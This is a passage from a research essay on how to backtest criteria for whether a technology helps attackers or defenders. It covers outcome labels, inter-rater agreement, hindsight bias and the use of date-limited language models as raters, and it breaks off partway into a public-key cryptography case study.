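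The data set can't supply outcome labels for a backtest because nothing in it shows whether a technology helped attackers or defenders. Vaynman and Volpe coded two traits, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They judged it from the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast someone could convert it to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The outcome they recorded was whether states reached an agreement and what kind of monitoring it contained.

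The list would also leave out most of the four main cases. Cryptography counts as support, information technology appears only as cyber weapons, and antibiotics are left out because they are not weapons. Satellites appear only as part of space technology. Air defense is the only one of the 24 technologies whose main purpose is to stop an attack, so a criterion that called everything offensive would do well on this list. A backtest needs a set of technologies that also includes locks, drugs and water filters.

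The codes depend heavily on dates. In the 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and American intelligence struggled to tell the two programs apart. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe therefore code rockets as hard to distinguish until 1970 and easy afterward. Satellites became harder to distinguish. Early satellites had clear purposes, but by the 1970s some spacecraft being built could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Drones became hard to distinguish around 2006, and firearms became easy to distinguish around 1840.

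A backtest of rockets set in 1965 could therefore reach a different verdict from one set in 1975, even if neither tester made a mistake. Someone who knows the history can place the boundary wherever it makes the theory look best. To reduce this risk, the code book has the coder write a timeline of each technology's development before any scoring. At the end, the coder returns to the original definition and checks whether drawing the category differently would have changed the codes.

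A technology's stage of development can matter as much as the date. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the same idea of distinguishability to large general-purpose AI models and finds that it varies across four stages: the inputs, the finished model's capabilities, the systems that companies build on it, and deployment. Nuclear technology is a simpler example, since, as Hickey notes, states may cooperate in tracking the material for bombs while competing over the deployment of the bombs.

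The government technology lists that Vaynman and Volpe reviewed might suit a backtest better than they suited arms control, because they are so broad. Vaynman and Volpe found such lists, including the US Department of Defense's 1986 Militarily Critical Technologies List, far too inclusive for a study of weapons because they covered almost every modern innovation that might preserve American superiority. The compilers of the 1986 list did not know which entries would become famous, so a tester who drew 30 at random would get some failures along with the successes. The sample would still lean toward military uses, since officials wrote the lists to keep technology away from adversaries. A tester would need another source for medicine and household safety.

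### Easy cases as controls

A tester can start with easy cases before trying hard ones. Seat belts and permissive action links (the code locks on American nuclear weapons) serve as defensive controls, and nuclear weapons serve as an offensive control. The table gives the expected answers under the definitions on the six-question sheet.

| Question | Seat belts | Permissive action links | Nuclear weapons |
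|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduces harm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Directly? | Yes | Yes | No verdict |
| 3. Without a central authority? | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Wide availability favors defenders? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Defense gains as both sides invest? | No verdict | No verdict | No |
| 6. Misuse short of catastrophic? | No verdict | Yes | No |
| Expected outcome label | Helped defenders | Helped defenders | Helped attackers |

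Even these cases produce some odd answers. Seat belts get "no verdict" on question 6 because people writing about them would not have thought to discuss how terrorists might use them. They get the same answer on question 5 because car crashes involve no attacker with a budget. Permissive action links get a no on question 3 because they are designed so that a central authority holds the codes. As with a national air-defense network, that no doesn't mean attackers gain.

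Nuclear weapons are an easy case only in a narrow setting, where a city is defending itself against a country already bombing it. There they clearly favor the attacker, because one aircraft could now do the damage that had taken hundreds. Whether they deter war between great powers is disputed, as it is for second-strike forces, so they can't serve as a control for that question.

Nuclear weapons also get so many noes that testers can't tell which question determined the result. The published method for working out a building's master key is a smaller offensive control that helps with this. It should get a no on question 4 and a yes on question 6, because it helped intruders but could not kill thousands of people. If testers judge nuclear weapons correctly but the master-key method incorrectly, they are probably reacting to how frightening a technology is.

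The controls also help check the judges. A judge who labels seat belts "neither" has misunderstood the instructions, and it is better to find that out before they judge a less clear case such as the internet.

### The outcome label

The outcome label records the change in expected harm to defenders, compared with the counterfactual baseline:

change = expected harm with the technology − expected harm without it

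A negative change means the technology helped defenders, a positive change means it helped attackers, and a change close to zero is labeled "neither". The tester has to name the defenders and the kind of harm, as for the six questions, and also say in advance how close to zero counts as "neither" and how many years to count.

The definition uses expected harm because outcomes depend partly on luck. A technology that created a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe raised expected harm even if the catastrophe never happened. For common harms such as burglary, the number of recorded cases is usually a reasonable substitute for expected harm, but for rare disasters the tester has to estimate a risk that nobody observed.

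An invented example shows how much the choices matter. In a farming region, thieves steal $20 million worth of tractors a year, half from large farms and half from small ones. A company starts selling a tractor alarm that gives off a constant radio signal and sounds a siren at the owner's house if the signal moves. The large farms buy it, but the small farms can't afford it.

For five years, the alarm cuts losses on the large farms from $10 million a year to $4 million. Some of the thieves move to the small farms, where losses rise from $10 million a year to $13 million. In the sixth year, thieves start using cheap radio receivers that lead them to any tractor with an alarm, and they learn to jam the signal once they arrive. Losses on the large farms rise to $15 million a year and stay there for the next decade. The small farms, whose tractors give off no signal, lose $7 million a year.

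Suppose that each group would have kept losing $10 million a year without the alarm, and that the tester counts any change under 5 percent as "neither".

| Who counts as the defender | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Large farms | $30 million less harm: helped defenders | $20 million more harm: helped attackers |
| Small farms | $15 million more harm: helped attackers | $15 million less harm: helped defenders |
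| All farms | $15 million less harm: helped defenders | $5 million more harm, under 2 percent: neither |

The same alarm can get any of the three labels, even when testers agree on the facts. Large and small farms get opposite labels at both dates, and both labels reverse between the first date and the second. A tester who reports only "neither" for the region after 15 years hides two large effects that cancel out.

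The choice of baseline can also change the verdict. Suppose manufacturers in a neighboring region, where nobody sold the alarm, began fitting better ignition locks in the sixth year and losses there fell by 40 percent. If the same would have happened in the first region without the alarm, each group there would have lost only $6 million a year from then on. The harm to all farms over 15 years would then be $85 million above the baseline instead of $5 million, and the verdict would change from "neither" to "helped attackers". The first region's records can't be used to determine which baseline is right, because they don't show what losses would have been without the alarm.

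Sometimes the realistic alternative is that the technology arrives later. If a rival company would have sold the same alarm two years later, the first company's decision only made events happen two years earlier, and the label should reflect the difference between the two timelines. This is often the right baseline for differential technology development, since its supporters mostly claim to be able to change when technologies arrive.

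### Tabarrok's case for a stable balance

All of this assumes that technologies shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that there is little historical evidence of large shifts, even during technological revolutions. He was writing about predictions that AI will make attacks much easier, and he wanted people who make them to carry a heavier burden of proof.

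His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. He asks how any theory of the balance could explain why the rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and air strikes. He writes that no technology has pushed the rate far outside its range between 1400 and 1650.

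He makes a similar argument about computers. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which was faster than the economy but roughly in line with it after he adjusted for the growing share of economic activity that takes place online. In biology, the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do.

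Tabarrok's explanation, which he calls an underdeveloped theory, is that real attackers also have to defend. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. Because everyone needs both abilities, a tool that makes invasion easier may do little to change who is powerful.

Several readers objected that war deaths do not measure the balance. Ben Stewart commented under the post that many other things affect how many people die in wars. He also listed technologies that people usually credit with shifting the balance, including castles, the cannon that defeated them, the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War, and tanks. He thought Tabarrok had to address these examples directly before dismissing them. He read the graph as supporting a narrower claim, that shifts in the balance aren't the main influence on how often wars happen or how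 intense they are.

Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, adds that the balance normally describes a pair of opponents and a particular territory, so a worldwide death rate measures something different. The death rate could even rise when defense is strong, because theorists of the balance expect wars to last longer then, and a long war can kill more people, as the First World War did. Cullen suggests looking at territory instead, and notes that Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four largest political groups could have controlled 100,000 years ago.

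This objection also applies to an outcome label based on harm. Machine guns helped armies hold ground between 1914 and 1918, and millions of soldiers died in the stalemate that followed. A tester could reasonably count lost territory as the harm and say that machine guns helped defenders, or count deaths and perhaps say the opposite.

Worldwide figures also mix wars of different sizes. A commenter on *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* puts deaths in the English Civil War at about 4.5 percent of the population, but the war barely affected the worldwide rate because it was confined to one country. The world wars killed a smaller share of the people in the countries involved but drew in much of the planet. A change in the global rate may therefore reflect wars becoming more connected rather than any change in weapons.

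Cullen originally also objected that the worst wars had become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide did not occur before 1600 and then happened several times a century. Vasco Grilo replied that the highest death rates had fallen from the seventeenth century to the eighteenth and again to the nineteenth. He quoted a 2018 study by Clauset, which found that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Cullen later wrote that the reply had moved him significantly away from this objection.

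Clauset's finding also weakens Tabarrok's argument. If the data are so noisy that seven decades without a world war can't establish a change, then the lack of a visible trend in the same data is weak evidence that nothing changed.

The historical record also leaves out weapons that nobody built. The commenter Gwern gave the examples of bombs many times larger than any ever tested and "salted" bombs designed to leave large areas radioactive for years. He argued that physicists don't seriously doubt such weapons are feasible, but that no sane government has a use for them. A graph of past war deaths would look the same whether or not they were possible. Only a handful of countries have ever been able to build them, so their restraint so far is a small sample. As with abandoned technologies, the record is missing cases, but here the missing cases are the dangerous ones, and leaving them out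 of a backtest would make the past look safer than it was.

Tabarrok's theory also has a gap. Another commenter, Wei Dai, noted that a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend. The claim that offense and defense go together seems most plausible for states, which have territory to hold. It offers little reassurance about terrorism, which is what worries many people about new biological technology. Stewart also thought that technologies could matter a great deal for violence by non-state groups, and gave homemade bombs as an example of a cheap weapon that requires an expensive defense.

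The evidence from computers is even weaker. One commenter noted that the public knows little about how many offensive cyber operations happen or what they achieve. Growth in one government's defense budget doesn't measure how often attackers got through.

### Scoring against a mostly neutral history

Tabarrok could still be right that most technologies deserve the label "neither", but war deaths can't prove it. His evidence fits a history in which individual technologies rarely shift the balance, and also one in which they often shift it a lot in opposite directions, as castles and then cannon did, so that the long-run average stays flat.

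The second history would be good for the criteria. Each technology would have a clear label, and a criterion that identified the direction of each shift would be valuable to anyone living through the decades before the next one. One commenter made this point, saying the important questions are how long it takes to reach a new equilibrium and what mischief happens in the meantime. He said the Mongols' advances in logistics gave them a 60-year advantage.

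If most technologies are neutral, though, a backtest is much harder to interpret. Suppose a tester has 100 technologies, of which 80 are labeled neutral, 12 as helping defenders and eight as helping attackers. The tester's criterion correctly identifies 15 of the 20 shifts and calls the other five neutral. It also wrongly classifies 24 of the 80 neutral technologies as shifts. It gets 71 of the 100 right, while a rule that always answers "neutral" gets 80.

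The criterion may still be more useful than the lazy rule, which would never lead a funder to speed up or delay anything. But only 15 of the 39 shifts it predicts are real. A single accuracy figure hides this, so the tester should report separately what share of real shifts the criterion predicted and what share of its predicted shifts were real.

None of the sheet's answers predicts "neither". "No verdict" describes the evidence and doesn't predict that the technology would change little. A tester who expects many neutral outcomes needs to add a rule before scoring, such as predicting "neither" when the yeses and noes are evenly balanced.

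A small test may contain no shifts. If 80 percent of technologies are neutral, four chosen at random will all be neutral about 41 percent of the time. Choosing famous technologies makes this less likely, since technologies often become famous by having large effects. But a test of only famous cases is weak evidence of how often the criterion would raise false alarms on ordinary ones.

### When judges disagree

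Two careful people can know the same history and still label a technology differently. Political scientist Jack Levy's 1984 paper *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* reviewed how earlier writers had described the balance in different periods. They disagreed about some periods, partly because they meant different things by the balance, such as the ease of taking territory or the advantage of striking first. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague and broad to be useful in theoretical work.

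The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt. 1* describes the belief that there is an offense-defense balance as the first and most important misconception about the subject. Labels that specify an attacker, a defender, a harm and a period avoid some of this problem, but people can still disagree about the baseline or which evidence to trust.

To find out how serious the disagreement is, a tester can ask two or more people to label the same technologies independently and then compare their answers. The share of matching labels is easy to calculate but misleading, because people who guess will sometimes match by accident. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

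kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two judges label 20 technologies as follows.

| | Judge B: defenders | Judge B: attackers | Judge B: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: defenders | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Judge A: attackers | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
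| Judge A: neither | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70 percent. To find the agreement expected by chance, the tester multiplies the two judges' rates for each label and adds the results. Judge A says "defenders" 40 percent of the time and Judge B 30 percent, which gives 12 percent. The figures for "attackers" and "neither" are 5 and 18 percent, so the expected agreement is 35 percent. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.54. Researchers often look for a kappa of at least 0.6 or 0.7, though these thresholds are only conventions.

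Correcting for chance is especially important when most of the technologies helped neither side. Suppose each judge labels 18 of the 20 technologies "neither" and two "helped defenders", but they choose different pairs. They agree on 16 technologies, or 80 percent, which is higher than in the previous example. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. The judges don't agree on any technology that helped defenders, and only those labels could credit a criterion for predicting a shift.

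When the judges disagree about how a technology turned out, it is safer to label it "contested" and score the criterion twice, once with each judge's answers. Having the judges talk until they agree would produce tidier labels, but it could hide a real dispute if one judge argues better than the other. If the criterion does well with Judge A's labels and badly with Judge B's, the scores depend as much on the judges' disagreement about history as on the quality of the criterion.

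## Reconstructing what could be known at the time

The fourth step of a backtest is to answer the six questions as a careful reader would have answered them on the assessment date. Someone who has just labeled the technology's outcome will have trouble judging what people could have foreseen. A tester who already knows that thieves learned to track the tractor alarm by its radio signal will find that weakness hard to miss in a brochure written before the first sale.

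Knowing the outcome can distort how the rater, the person answering the questions, reads the documents. Psychologists have studied this problem for half a century. A rater who doesn't know the outcome can still be misled, because people tend to keep the documents that later events made interesting.

### Fischhoff's three experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight bias. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to four possible outcomes. One passage covered the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 soldiers but fought bravely on terrain that suited their raids, and the British officers became cautious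 only after serious defeats.

Fischhoff split the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence stating which of the four outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so three of these groups received false information. The table gives the average answers of the 100 students who read the passage in English.

| Outcome | Probability from students with no outcome | Probability from students who read that it had happened |
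|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely to the uninformed students, so the bias should be worst for the technologies that surprised people most.

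The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Among those who read the Hebrew version, the officers' slowness to learn caution scored 4.28 when no outcome was given, 5.78 when students were told the British had won, and 4.11 when they were told the Gurkhas had won. A tester who picks documents for an evidence file makes the same kind of judgment, so knowing the outcome may bias the file before anyone answers a question.

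In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had not known it. In the third, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. The third task resembles that of a tester, who has to work out what a ministry or a foundation would have concluded from the documents of the time.

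Learning from an outcome can be reasonable. In Fischhoff's example, a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four nearly identical wars should raise her estimate of their chances after hearing of a third victory. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) considers it sensible to use such knowledge to plan the next decision, but an error to use it to judge what an earlier person should have seen. A backtest needs hindsight to label the outcomes but must not use it to produce the six answers.

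### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rater who knew the outcome would give a higher estimate than about 65 percent of those who did not. Studies that used real events or case histories, which are closest to a backtest, found smaller effects than studies that used trivia questions.

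An earlier review, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), covered 122 studies and described the effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. With groups of equal size, that correlation converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews disagree less than it seems.

Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than in the reviews. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, both of whom also measured depressive symptoms, did not find the bias. Two failures don't outweigh nearly a hundred studies, but they are a reason to doubt that any single figure will apply to a panel of raters reading old patents.

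Telling raters about hindsight bias and asking them to be careful probably won't reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings have no discernible effect, although helping people reconstruct past perspectives might do some good. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias, by any method, did not report smaller effects than other studies.

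Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about one method, which they call "consider the opposite". They describe an experiment in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and several candidate diagnoses, then learned which was correct. Physicians who first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the rest, though they still showed some. This is compatible with the discouraging average from Guilbault and colleagues, which combines every kind of attempt to reduce the bias.

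Before answering each question in a backtest, a rater could write down one or two reasons the technology might have helped the other side. A longer list can increase hindsight bias, because people who struggle to produce ten reasons for an outcome that didn't happen take the difficulty as a sign that it was never likely. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

They also describe an effect that can mislead anyone who has just estimated a counterfactual baseline. Imagining a different ending tends to reduce hindsight bias, but imagining a different *cause* that explains the ending tends to increase it. An athlete's fans who think "if she had trained harder, she would have won" find the defeat more predictable because they now have an explanation for it. A tester who works out what would have happened without the tractor alarm builds the same kind of explanation. It is safer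 to have one person assign the outcome labels and another answer the six questions, or at least to answer the questions before assigning the labels.

### Documents that survived because of the outcome

Suppose that in 1920 a bank asks 40 locksmiths about a new safe. Thirty-six praise it, and four warn that heat would soften the hinges. Ten years later, thieves are opening the safe with blowtorches. The bank's lawyers keep the four warning letters for a lawsuit, and a clerk throws the other letters away.

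A modern tester gives the surviving file to a rater who has never heard of the safe. The rater reads four warnings and concludes that thieves would benefit. This rater has no hindsight bias but still misjudges what a careful person would have thought in 1920, when nine in ten letters were favorable.

Now suppose all 40 letters survive, and the rater knows about the blowtorches. The four warnings stand out, the other 36 letters look complacent, and the rater reaches the same verdict. The two problems need different remedies. Hiding the outcome from the rater doesn't fix the first file, because letters are missing from it, and a complete archive does little for a rater who already knows the outcome.

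History books are poor guides to what evidence a backtest should include, since their writers choose material knowing the outcome. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won. Fischhoff also quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and observed that a signal is always clear after the event but obscure and "pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

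### Fixing the date and filling the file

The tester can start by tying the assessment date to a decision that somebody could have made differently, such as the first grant, publication or sale. The same kind of decision should set the date for every technology in the test. Otherwise, a tester who wants a criterion to succeed can move the date a year or two later so that the available evidence includes an early warning.

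This rule works badly for technologies with no clear beginning. Engineers built the internet over decades, and its first grant, first message and first paying customer came many years apart. The best a tester can do is choose two dates, answer the questions as of each, and report both results even if they conflict.

The tester also has to decide whose knowledge the file should represent. A secret military study may have existed at the time, but no charitable foundation could have read it. The study therefore belongs in a file for the defense ministry but not in one for the foundation, and the same technology can fairly get a different verdict in each case.

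The tester should collect documents by subject and date rather than by importance, so that knowing the outcome doesn't guide the search. For example, the tester could collect every issue of four trade journals from the five years before the assessment date, or a random sample if there are too many to read. Search terms should be the words people used at the time, because searching for a technology's later name mostly finds documents by people who knew what it became. The tester should also collect proposals for rival technologies, since a funder at the time would have been comparing them.

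Discarded letters can't be recovered, and a journal that failed in its third year may not be in any library. The tester can record which kinds of source are missing. If the records of the people most likely to misuse a device are gone, and the surviving sources don't mention misuse, the tester should enter "no verdict" on the sheet, as they would if nobody had discussed it.

Later text also gets into old documents. A reprint may have an editor's introduction, a new edition of a textbook may have a corrected chapter, and a library catalog may give the wrong year. Once a later sentence is in the file, raters are unlikely to notice that it doesn't belong. Roese and Vohs open their review of hindsight bias with a physician who testifies that a colleague should have seen a tumor on an X-ray. The physician has a more recent X-ray on which the tumor is obvious, but the earlier one looks fine to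 the unaided eye.

### Hiding the answer from raters

Since warnings don't help much, the alternative is to use raters who don't know how the technology turned out. There are two ways to do this, and both work far better for obscure technologies than for famous ones.

A tester can disguise the technology by removing names, dates and places from the file, but this fails for one as famous as penicillin. Almost any rater would recognize "a substance from a mold that kills bacteria". A vaguer phrase, such as "a treatment for a common hazard", hides the drug's identity but also leaves out what a rater needs to judge who could misuse it and how badly. There may be no wording that hides the identity and keeps this information. Disguise also removes laws, rivalries and other details of the setting that can affect the verdict.

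The other way is to find raters who have never come across the case. Fischhoff did this by choosing events that were familiar enough for students to give intelligent answers but unfamiliar enough that none of them would know what had happened. Very few adults know that little about antibiotics or the internet. People who know nothing about the history of cryptography are easier to find, but many of them couldn't follow a technical paper from 1976.

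Specialists can follow the paper, but they usually know the history too, and their expertise does little to protect them from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that experts showed less of it, but Guilbault and colleagues, using a stricter definition of expertise, found no relationship between expertise and the bias.

Even a rater who has never heard of a device knows what century it comes from, and so knows some of what happened afterward. Someone reading a file from 1950 knows that computers became cheap and that the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. This probably affects answers to question 6 especially, because disasters that never happened are easy to dismiss as implausible.

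Testers can check how well a disguise worked by asking each rater at the end to name the technology. They should report separately the answers of raters who recognized it, but they should not set aside everyone who correctly guessed the *outcome*, because some will have done so by reading the file well, and a funder would most want those raters' judgment.

The tester can also use Fischhoff's design to measure the remaining bias. Half the raters get the file alone, and the other half get the same file with one extra sentence stating the outcome. The difference between the two groups' answers shows how much knowing the outcome changes them. This too requires a technology that the raters given the file alone don't recognize. It might work well for a random sample of forgotten entries from the 1986 Militarily Critical Technologies List. For the four main cases, the tester can't find raters who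 don't already know the outcome, and can only apply a rough correction estimated from the obscure technologies.

### Maxim, Ufimtsev and forecasts from the time

A forecast written before the outcome avoids much of this problem, because its writer didn't know what would happen. The document's date is essential, because people can misremember what they predicted. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of outcomes such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

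Memoirs and interviews, even from people who were there, are no substitute for documents written at the time. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. A retired official and a retired critic may therefore sincerely give opposite accounts of the same decision.

Dated forecasts can also mislead, because the best known are often the ones that proved spectacularly right or wrong. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about resistant bacteria is famous partly because it came true, and Hiram Maxim's assurance that his machine gun would make war impossible is famous because it didn't. Maxim also had a financial interest in selling the gun, which a tester should record alongside his remark.

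Maxim was not alone in making this argument. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, writes that countless inventors, including Alfred Nobel, believed they could end or restrain war by inventing a weapon too horrible to use. Roland thinks each new weapon before the nuclear age added to the killing, but he sees growing evidence that the hydrogen bomb may stop great wars. If he is right, the argument was wrong many times before it was possibly right once. A tester who had read only about Maxim would learn to ignore it, while one who had read only about the Cold War might trust it too much.

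Using only what was known at the time, a tester applying the six questions would have had reason to doubt Maxim's claim that the machine gun would end war. A machine gun can prevent war only by frightening other people, so the claimed benefit gets a no on question 2, as the benefit of second-strike nuclear forces does. The questions would have been less useful for predicting what the gun did, because Maxim's forecast doesn't address whether it would help attackers or defenders. Many old forecasts have similar gaps because people predicted what interested them, so a tester may have to leave most of the six questions blank.

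The Soviet censors who let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar are a more worrying case, because they weren't selling a weapon. Their job was to spot military value, in a country that took secrecy seriously. Sandberg adds that Ufimtsev had also heard that the work had no significant economic value. Modern readers have heard of stealth bombers, which may be why the censors' mistake looks absurd to them and putting such a surface on a bomber seems obvious. Similarly, in Fischhoff's experiment, students who had read of a Gurkha victory found it more likely than those who had not.

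People also tell this story only because of how it ended. If the same censors rightly passed a thousand papers on radio waves that never mattered to any air force, nobody would write about those. The story would be the same whether the censors made one mistake in a thousand papers, which would be a good record, or one in three, which would be a terrible one.

To find out whether the evidence was there in the 1960s, a tester could collect 50 papers on radio waves that the censors passed in those years, including Ufimtsev's, remove the authors' names, and ask radar engineers which ones had military value. If most of them picked Ufimtsev's, the censors missed evidence they had. If they did no better than chance, no checklist would have caught his paper. The engineers would need to have never heard of stealth, so they would be hard to find.

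### Language models that stop at a date

Researchers can now build something close to a rater who has never heard of stealth by training a language model only on older text. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, so one trained only on text from before 1913 should contain no information about the First World War.

Ordinary language models are unsuitable because their training text includes the outcomes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, point out that any apparent foresight about a historical event could simply be memory, a form of leakage known as lookahead bias. They add that a modern model's effective cutoff date can differ from the reported one, so a tester can't safely rely on the official figure. Telling such a model to answer as if it were 1976 resembles Fischhoff's second experiment, in which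 a similar instruction barely helped people. Luo and colleagues compared a modern model with date-limited ones, but they did not measure how much memory inflates a modern model's score when it "forecasts" the past.

One study took 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia timelines and measured how surprising each description was to several models, in bits per byte, which is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability. For the date-limited models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterward. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed flat and fell slightly for recent decades. A model that gives no higher surprise for events in 1965 than for events in 1865 is no use for reconstructing what people in 1900 could foresee.

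Luo and colleagues then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when each had happened. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The lenient standard did not require the year.

| Model | Text ends | Earlier events recalled (strict / lenient) | Later events recalled (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
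| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

The last column should contain only zeros. The leaks are small, at most about nine events out of 1,025 for talkie, but this partly reflects the models' limited knowledge. TimeCapsuleLLM, for example, shows no leaks but also almost no knowledge of earlier events. A modern model, Gemini, helped select the questions, and they cover only well-known events. The test would therefore miss a leaked article about an obscure device, which is the leak that would matter in a backtest of that device.

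Later information leaks into training text much as it does into an evidence file. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals and other serials that the library had dated by the year the series began. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. The model still contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Levine and colleagues name wrong dates and later footnotes among the ways such text can enter. They also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages can insert modern facts.

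Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce modern influence. A newly trained model only continues text, and developers usually use examples from modern people or models to teach it to converse. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behavior. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting their example answers to words from the historical passage behind each one, plus a short list of common words such as "the". A tester could avoid the problem by using the model before it is taught to converse and comparing the probabilities it assigns to two statements, that a device will mostly help thieves and that it will mostly help householders.

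Such a comparison would be of doubtful value today. TypewriterLM got 43 percent right on a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, while a small modern model got 77 percent. Poor transcription is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that, given the same computing power, models trained on conventionally scanned text reached 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. In April 2026 the group was training a much larger model and expected further improvement with more text. For now, these models are more promising as a check on human raters than as a replacement.

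The cutoff dates of these models also fit most of the four cases poorly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists other families, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Luo and colleagues report that StoriesLM runs from 1900 to 1963. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) adds a model of classical Chinese built for research on knowledge cutoffs. None of these models has a cutoff after 1963 and before 1999, the period in which public-key cryptography appeared, the internet opened to the public and companies began selling detailed satellite images. The available cutoffs cover only the antibiotics case, which is judged in 1945.

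For that case a tester could add a date-limited model to the human raters, but the model's training data would have gaps, as the bank's letters do. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, weighted toward American publications. Librarians chose which books to keep, and their choices introduce a kind of hindsight that a cutoff date doesn't remove.

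## Public-key cryptography, judged in 1976 and in 1996

Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages and sign documents electronically. This case has two assessment dates, each tied to a real decision. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) made the idea public in November 1976, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded the work. In July 1996, the US Senate was considering a bill to loosen export controls on encryption software.

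### How strangers share a secret

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages needed copies of the same key, delivered by a safe route such as a courier. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that n people form (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a network of 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys. They thought it unrealistic to expect businesses to wait for a courier before a first conversation.

"New Directions in Cryptography" (1976) proposed giving each user two matching keys, one published in a directory and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with a user's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it.

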